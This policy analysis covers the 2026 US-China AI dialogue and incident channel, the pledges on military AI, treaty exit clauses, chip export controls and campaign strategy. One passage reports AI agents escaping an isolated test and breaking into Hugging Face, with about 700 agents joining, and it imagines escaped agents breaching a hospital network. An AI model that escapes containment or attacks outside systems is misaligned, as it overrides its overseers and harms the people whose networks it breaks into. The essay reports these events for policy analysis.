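The two governments chose to be more specific about trade than about AI. According to the White House, China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The texts also specify tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. For AI, they contain no comparable figure, and the only date is for the next conversation.

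The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them an "important pathway" and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

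The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese officials might mistake the breach for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to notice the breach and tell Washington, where an official would have to decide it was serious enough to report to a rival. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

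A hotline also works only if each side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. The Cold War precedent is more encouraging, in that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the hotline limited no weapons, and the treaty came out of years of separate negotiation.

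### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Bessent announced on television the next day that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Moments later he described a narrower promise, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions," and then said that no major operation should begin without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes all three versions.

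A ban on machines making any military decision alone would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, but a rule that a person must launch each major operation would let a general give one order and leave every later choice to the drones.

China's account does not contain any version of the pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should jointly guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had used the phrase about human control since 2023. The readout does not mention military AI or the dialogue. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear pledge. China may have agreed to something in Shenzhen and chosen not to publicize it, or Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of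 military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

It is therefore uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. The Korea Times had guessed in September that "the next exchange" meant the Shenzhen summit. If so, the two sides held it as promised. But neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, with delegations and an agenda. Officials may have held one quietly. If the presidents' conversation was the whole exchange, it covered AI, trade, Taiwan, Iran and drugs in an hour, which left no time to compare testing methods.

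The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Setting a date for a working session, naming the people who will lead it or agreeing on a definition of an incident would each be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

### What the September surge can explain

American alarm about AI rose sharply in the weeks before Xi's visit. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks. A senior safety researcher still at the company put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent. Judging by the dates, this alarm could have influenced only part of the agreement that followed within weeks, though campaigners could easily credit it for the whole.

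| 2026 | US-China talks | Public alarm and American politics |
|---|---|---|
| May 13–15 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing | |
| July 21–23 | Reuters reports planned AI talks; Trump confirms | |
| Early September | | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown |
| September 20 | Bessent presses for an incident channel | |
| September 21 | Trump has yet to approve the channel | |
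| September 24–25 | Trump and Xi agree on the dialogue and the channel | |
| November 3 | | Republicans lose control of Congress |
| November 16 | US tightens chip controls | |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |

The surge cannot explain why the two governments planned a dialogue, because Reuters reported the plan at least six weeks before Coxon resigned. Public concern had been growing before that, and it may have helped put AI on the agenda in May or July. But Trump did not mention worried voters when he confirmed the talks. He called AI "probably the biggest thing anybody's ever seen" and said that whoever won the race would probably win overall.

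The incident channel came later. Trump was still deciding on September 21, when the alarm was at its height and an election was six weeks away, so public opinion could have influenced him. His public statements give little sign that it did. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) says that Trump repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. At the September summit he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If he had approved the channel to reassure voters, he would probably have told them it made them safer.

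AI incidents are a better explanation for the channel. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Stan writes that the US proposal in New York was for alerts about AI incidents that count as national security threats, which would fit such an attack. Bessent's list of possible future subjects includes AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to private groups. These dangers became easier to imagine after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But no official has publicly traced the proposal to the Hugging Face attack.

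The break-in may also have frightened the public, in which case alarm could have risen just before the policy changed without causing the change.

Trade bargaining explains why AI was discussed at all. The same officials negotiated on AI and tariffs. Both presidents wanted a friendly summit, and they could announce something on AI without either side making a concession. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the wider summit either, though the leaders extended their trade truce by two months.

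Xi had his own reasons to agree. The talks give China equal standing in managing the most important new technology, which matters to Beijing. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity." In September, both governments used the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in their texts, and Xi has repeated the longer phrase since. Chinese public pressure is not needed to explain any of this, since Chinese complaints about AI are mostly about jobs and scams.

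In the summer, Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, gave a more cynical explanation. Chen predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and called Trump's approach a tactic for the midterm elections, after which Washington would openly return to containing China. The clauses were toothless, as Chen predicted, and thirteen days after the vote the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

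Yet Bessent was still promoting the dialogue after the election. If Chen is right about the motive, voters did have an influence, but it may have had little to do with AI, since Trump could have wanted calm relations with China before an election to keep prices down.

American domestic pressure is easiest to see in the talks on farming. Trump said in his opening remarks that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump after Republican losses in agricultural states, and that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. The two governments had set up a working group on agriculture by September, and in November they were planning its first meeting.

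Farmers have political advantages that people worried about AI lack. They are concentrated in certain states, politicians expect them to remember how they were treated, and a negotiator can meet their demands by getting China to buy a certain number of tons. The 73 percent of Americans who worry that AI could threaten human survival have not agreed on a similarly specific request. A demand for "a joint definition of an AI incident by March" would give Bessent something concrete to ask He Lifeng for, which "slow down" does not.

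The surge in alarm therefore probably played no part in starting the dialogue, and at most a small part in getting the channel approved. This is only weak evidence that mass campaigns in general are ineffective, because the alarm was a few weeks old and few of the people who felt it were asking for an agreement with China. The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, by contrast, pressured the Reagan administration for years.

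### The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the UN appeal

Public alarm explains somewhat better another outcome of that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, about three weeks after Coxon resigned. The companies had a clear reason to make the accord's voluntary commitments, since voters and members of Congress were demanding binding rules. Officials may have begun drafting it earlier, so here too the timing is only suggestive.

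Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the Accord has led Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to agree to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. None of this binds China. But an American company that already keeps records for an auditor could show them to an inspector more easily, so the Accord might make a treaty less burdensome. The Accord might also let the government tell worried voters that it has dealt with the problem.

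Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be of some use to Washington and Beijing, which could borrow the definition of a serious incident if the six countries agree on one.

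On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China already says it wants the UN at the center of AI governance, and it can support the appeal without giving anything up until someone drafts the oversight rules. The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI in principle, so an American campaign for a UN treaty is seeking the form of agreement the administration is least likely to accept. A bilateral agreement with the same limits would avoid that objection, but the administration would still be reluctant to limit American companies.

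### What a binding agreement would still need

The September texts commit the two countries to talk and to warn each other. To limit frontier AI, they would also have to agree on what to measure, how to check it, what happens to a violator, how each government would win approval at home, and how the limit ends. Campaigners rarely discuss the last point, but a government may refuse to enter an agreement if it cannot see how to leave.

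Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some weaker states do not, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centers. Countries would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

AI would still advance under such a cap, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computing power. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a hypothetical rate, then after three years a developer could do under the cap what would have required eight times as much computing power when the treaty was signed. The treaty would therefore need a way to tighten the cap as well as relax it.

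Finke surveyed major treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that named conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single country could leave, so negotiators on AI would have little to copy.

A fixed term is the simplest option. Everyone can see when it ends, and negotiators can use the time to work out something better. But companies that expect the limit to expire would stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the day after. The renewal date would also attract lobbying. A short term can turn into repeated bargaining, as the trade truce shows. Its current extension runs out on January 10, 2027, and at every expiry either side can ask for something in return for renewing.

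A treaty could instead let scientists decide, lifting the cap once an expert council judged that development had become safe. That would come closest to the purpose of the cap, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter most. Beijing, for example, might think the council too slow if most of its members came from Western universities. A narrower task, such as judging whether researchers had solved certain technical problems, would leave less room for dispute, but nobody can be sure today that those problems are the right ones.

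Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would run for a fixed period, and a new organization, founded at the start, would set the conditions for relaxing it afterward. Countries could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. Washington would probably find the new organization the hardest part to accept, since it resembles the global governance that Kratsios rejects. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a more modest body, a joint commission to settle disputes about their missile treaties, with delegates from the two governments and no outside authority over either.

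A withdrawal clause needs a notice period, and Finke suggests four months, based on the time it took to build the fastest frontier data center so far. If a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, the signatories would need to be able to leave the treaty before that country could overtake them. A four-month notice period is shorter than most, and would fall at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

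A short notice period is also dangerous between the United States and China. A country that has given notice is still bound until the period ends, but it can spend those months buying chips and preparing a training run, and its rival will do the same. Four months is within the range of estimates for the American lead in late 2026. China might fear that the United States would leave as soon as it had a new technique to exploit, and the United States might fear that China would leave as soon as it had caught up. Longer notice would reassure each country about the other but make both more vulnerable to a country outside the treaty.

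Even if a treaty limiting the size of training runs had no exit clause, either country could still abandon it, because no court could force them to keep their runs small. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, but the United States never ratified that convention.

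Preventing withdrawal from a treaty would also be an American movement's longest task. A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators to enter into force, but recent presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump took it out of the INF Treaty in 2019. Each gave the required six months' notice, and neither withdrawal drew protests close to the size of those in the 1980s.

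## What can be done without the agreement of every major power

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two ways to get a worldwide pause without first persuading Beijing. A small group of countries could begin a treaty that others join later, or the few companies that make advanced AI chips could stop supplying them. Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops in the 1990s suggests a third, in which one large market refuses a product and producers elsewhere change what they make. Campaigners could try all three in countries where officials answer to voters. Each should be judged by whether it would stop or slow a government determined to build frontier AI, and for how long.

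### Treaties that began without the great powers

In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty body that decides by consensus, tightened the rules on antipersonnel landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited every government that wanted a ban to negotiate one elsewhere and return to Ottawa to sign it, which 122 countries did in December 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had been lobbying for five years, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

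A similar campaign won a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, says the landmine treaty inspired this one. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | Members | Main countries outside | What they did afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | More than 160 | US, Russia, China, India | The US and China exported none for decades; Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine |
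| Cluster munitions, 2008 | More than 110 | US, Russia, China, Ukraine | The last American manufacturer quit in 2016; the US sent old stocks to Ukraine in 2023 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO | None disarmed; China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to about 600 by 2025 |

The landmine treaty has the best record of the three. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and clearance continues. In 2025, 163 square kilometers were cleared and 115,000 mines destroyed, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

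It is harder to show that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty changed countries outside it. The US stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and China in 1996, so the treaty cannot have caused either decision, though the campaign that led to it may have helped. American restraint also weakened when mines looked useful again, and in November 2024 President Biden agreed to send some to Ukraine.

Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines for their own borders. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to the civil war in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and to Syria.

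The treaty banning cluster munitions may have hurt an American company even though it didn't bind the US government. Textron, the last US manufacturer, said in 2016 that the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. But the Pentagon kept its stocks, and so had some to send to Ukraine seven years later.

Countries outside these treaties mostly gave up weapons they could easily do without. The American military had other ways to defend a position and other bombs to drop, but no nuclear-armed state thinks it has a substitute for its warheads. Governments that see frontier AI as the basis of future military and economic power will probably treat it more like the warheads. A treaty among countries that were never going to build frontier AI would not delay China's development of it.

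Such a treaty could still be useful if it kept developers from avoiding limits by moving abroad. If the US capped training runs, an American company might try to move its largest ones to a country with cheap power and no cap. Treaty members could agree in advance not to host them. This would help enforce a limit that one major power had already adopted, but would do nothing about a state that trains its models at home.

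### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva decision

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013, campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. It works mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where Russia, China and the US all have a veto. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 member countries met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the coalition counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

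*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to the text. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the drafts themselves show how much the majority gave up.

| When | What the draft said |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
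| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mostly restates existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final text gives a group of government experts two years to draft something that may or may not be binding, and any member can still block it in 2028.

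Russia did the most to block a mandate, but several democracies resisted too. The US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named the US, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Only a day before the conference ended, Bessent had announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions made by AI. So thirteen years of campaigning had not won over the governments campaigners could most easily reach, and Beijing's attitude was not the main obstacle.

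China's position is vaguer than Russia's. Since 2018 it has said it favors banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few weapons anyone wants to build. For example, a weapon counts only if no human can stop it once it is launched.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol covers the clearance of explosives left after a war, not which weapons armies may use. The great powers accepted the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which PauseAI cites as a precedent, before any army relied on the weapon, so the ban is not an example of going ahead without them.

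Supporters of a treaty could now take negotiations outside the CCW, as Canada did in 1996, or go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Either route would probably produce a treaty within a few years, but without Russia and the US. The treaty might make drones that hunt people on their own less acceptable, which would lead some armies to keep a human in control. It would not cover the training of frontier models.

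### Who can cut off the chips

A state that refuses to sign any agreement still needs hardware to build AI, and most of it depends on companies in five places that hold free elections. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier AI. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest circuits. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply chemicals and other tools.

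PauseAI argues that if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML paused, the entire AI industry would pause. That is too strong for Nvidia, because Google designs its own chips and trains models on them. The claim is closer to the truth for TSMC and ASML. A supply pause would prevent growth in computing power, but the chips already in data centers would keep working for years, and so would the ASML machines already in factories.

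It would also be a lot to ask of Dutch and Taiwanese voters. ASML and TSMC are the most valuable companies in their countries, and Taiwan regards its chip industry as part of its defense. These governments have restricted exports at Washington's request, not because of protests. The Dutch government, for example, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after heavy American lobbying.

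### How the controls work

Under American export controls, a company needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell an advanced chip to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because their manufacturers use American technology. BIS can refuse applications by default or judge each one on its merits.

The US introduced its main controls on AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. In January 2026 it loosened them for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The change followed a meeting between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes the conditions. Sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short and that the Chinese buyers screened their own users,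 and an American laboratory had to test the chips. Nvidia also had to route the chips through the US and pay a 25 percent tariff. None of these conditions concerned how the buyers would train or test their models, so the US gave up some of its leverage without asking for anything on AI safety.

By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell to China. Few arrived, because the Chinese government restricted imports to build up its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November.

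China is unlikely to sign a treaty capping AI in return for chips it is already turning away, though it might for newer ones. It also has leverage over the US. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the US suspended a new export rule as part of the truce that followed.

### What the controls have cost China, and how they leak

The controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Kessler had an interest in saying that the controls worked, but even a figure several times higher would have been small compared with Nvidia's sales.

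Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones, partly because export controls can be evaded, most simply by smuggling. US and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025.

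Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries, because the controls covered shipping chips to China but not using chips in Malaysia over the internet. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. An export lawyer cited in the article thinks this may have happened in data centers abroad. If so, the controls made training less convenient and more expensive for Chinese companies but did not stop them from using the best hardware.

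In November 2026 the US tried to block China's indirect access to AI chips. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need extra licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licenses, so it is too early to judge the effect. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which gives the company a strong reason to oppose it.

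China is also making its own chips. Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that within a year of the American restrictions, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone. Amir concludes that the controls moved capability instead of removing it. But SMIC still had to work without ASML's best machines, so its advanced chips took longer and cost more to produce. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028.

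Training on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, needs no smuggled hardware and takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Chip licenses cannot prevent distillation because the copying happens through ordinary accounts.

### How long a shortage of chips delays a developer

A rough calculation shows how long the controls, if they held, could delay a Chinese developer. Suppose American companies halt at their present level and the developer needs *r* times its current computing power to match them. If its computing power grows by a factor of *g* every year, it will catch up after log *r* / log *g* years.

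| Computing power now, as a share of what it needs | Supply grows fourfold a year | Supply doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 months | 1 year |
| One quarter | 1 year | 2 years |
| One tenth | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 4 months |

Controls help by making the initial shortage larger and slowing the growth that follows. Going from the top left of the table to the bottom right adds almost three years to the delay. But better algorithms shorten these delays. If improvements halve the computing power needed every year, a developer whose supply doubles will catch up as fast as one whose supply grows fourfold without those improvements, so the second column's delays shrink to the first's.

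Chip controls could slow a determined Chinese program by several months to a few years, though most of that delay would disappear once China could make advanced chips in large numbers. Such a delay is long in AI, and longer than any treaty among smaller states could achieve. It would improve safety only if American companies also slowed down. Otherwise the controls would just widen the American lead, which is what most of their supporters in Washington want.

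The public has had little to do with chip policy so far, while Huang's lobbying helped loosen it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The November rule came days after Huang resigned over ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

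Congress is more open to public pressure. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to rented computing, and senators have proposed tracking chips, reviewing licenses for China and making the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions. A campaign could add support for these measures, but they already have powerful backers. Its distinctive contribution would be to ask for limits on American developers as well.

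### The Gulf states

The controls have had a clearer effect on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both monarchies want to become AI powers and have plenty of money and energy, but neither has an advanced chip industry. Since 2023 they have needed American licenses for the best chips.

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, used to work closely with Chinese suppliers. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. A year later, during a visit by Trump, the US and the UAE announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi designed to draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. In November 2025, the US allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best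 chips.

G42 broke with China because it wanted chips that only the US could license. Emirati voters did not force the break, and G42 did not need to share Washington's view of Huawei. The US could use the same dependence to help limit frontier AI by making it a condition of each license that nobody uses the chips for training runs above a certain size. A Gulf government that refused would have to wait until China could export comparable chips in quantity, which would probably take years because China does not have enough for itself.

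So far, though, American officials have used Gulf licenses to keep out Chinese technology and win business for American companies. They could use the licenses to enforce a limit on AI only if they wanted such a limit, and every large campus they approve gives another government a reason to oppose one.

### What Europe did to genetically modified crops

Market rules don't require a license or a treaty. In 1996 the first American shipments of genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe, months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The two were unrelated, but Europeans had stopped trusting official assurances about food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

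The protests against genetically modified (GM) food were small but attracted a lot of press coverage. Campaigners also pressed supermarkets, which removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998 and 1999. Several governments included Green ministers or other allies of the movement. In June 1999 five countries said they would block new approvals, which was enough to stall the European Union's approval system. The EU approved no new GM crop or food from October 1998 until May 2004.

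This affected producers elsewhere. American maize exports to the EU, once worth about $300 million a year, almost stopped. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat developed for North America, after farmers there warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. The effect also lasted, and in 2018 European farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the US.

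The protesters stopped some GM products, but the technology kept developing. American farmers went on planting GM maize and soybeans because they had other customers, and Europe itself kept buying GM soy for animal feed.

China comes closest in this history to a determined state developer. It began growing GM cotton in 1997, before the European moratorium, and in 2008 it started a research program worth about $3.5 billion. It certified a GM rice as safe in 2009 but never let farmers grow it commercially, partly because Chinese consumers distrusted it. In 2023 it approved its first GM maize and soybean varieties for commercial planting. European protest may have made Beijing more cautious about GM food, but it did not stop the research.

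### Whether AI companies need foreign customers as much

An AI company can leave a market without changing its model. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming uncertain regulation, and kept developing them. Other times, companies change their products to stay. After Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and ChatGPT was back within about a month. But those changes were cheap, and OpenAI was not asked to train a smaller model.

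European rules can affect how companies train models everywhere when the rules apply to the model itself. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, and no company wants to train a separate model for Europe just to avoid doing this elsewhere. That may make models somewhat safer everywhere. A cap on model size would cost companies far more. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, $20 billion of it in Europe, and Europe bars any company that trains a model above a certain size anywhere in the world. If the next model would bring in another $40 billion elsewhere, the company will give up Europe and train it. But if Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada join the ban and together account for $30 billion more, the company would lose $50 billion by training the model, which is more than it would gain.

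Europe would also have to expect retaliation. The US, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's GM moratorium at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006. An American government that sees AI as a race would probably retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

Chinese developers would lose even less from a foreign ban, because their home market is huge and many of them publish their models' weights. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but anyone in Italy could still download the model. A military laboratory has no foreign customers. Market rules would therefore not slow a determined state developer, except by making it harder for private companies in that country to raise money abroad.

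### A treaty with the suppliers inside it

PauseAI's other precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, suggests how to combine a treaty with control of supply. The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, and made staying out costly by barring members from trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined. China did not sign at first, but it joined in 1991, after the members had created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

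An AI treaty could work the same way if the chip-making democracies were members. They would cap their own training runs, sell chips and chip-making machines only to countries that accepted the cap, and keep membership open to China. China could refuse and build everything itself, but it would be short of chips and have no new American models to copy. The delay would probably be closer to those at the bottom of the table above than to those at the top.

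CFCs were easier to give up than AI would be, because companies had substitutes to sell and nobody expected CFCs to provide a military advantage. The US was also a founding member of the Montreal Protocol, and a similar agreement on AI would need US participation even more. If the Netherlands and Japan tried to impose a cap without the US, they would have to cut off American developers as well as Chinese ones. The US could also stop the Dutch from building ASML's most advanced machines, because ASML makes the light source for them in San Diego.

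## How to divide effort between public campaigns and persuading officials

A donor who wants a worldwide limit on frontier AI can pay for marches, briefings for legislators, treaty drafting or private talks with Chinese experts. The groups doing this work disagree about why governments have not acted, so they also disagree about where more money would help.

### Whether politicians lack information or a reward

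Da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, make the organization's case for mass campaigning in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post from mid-2026. They list five conditions for a pause and say PauseAI can supply three.

| Condition | Who would supply it |
|---|---|
| A public mandate visible enough to make signing politically rewarding | PauseAI |
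| Enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible choice | Mostly experts and policy groups |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make holding out unattractive | PauseAI |
| A technical and legal framework ready to use | Mostly experts and policy groups |
| The capacity to turn a sudden event into political action | PauseAI |

The claim that the third condition is met is the weakest, because China is one of the major powers and PauseAI has no organized presence in Asia yet. With a budget of about $1 million a year, PauseAI would concentrate on starting chapters there. Those chapters could press the governments of India or Japan, but the Chinese authorities would almost certainly shut down a chapter in Beijing.

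PauseAI is more convincing about elected politicians. At its conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think many politicians are already persuaded but do nothing because "they face no political constituency that cares about existential risk." A politician who takes up an odd-sounding cause alone gets all the blame if it proves foolish, and a visible movement makes the cause look less odd.

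ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs legislators in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, thinks most politicians have never heard the argument. Its leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) that winning a legislator's support often takes only "a single honest conversation." Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign, more than 110 in all. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff at the time.

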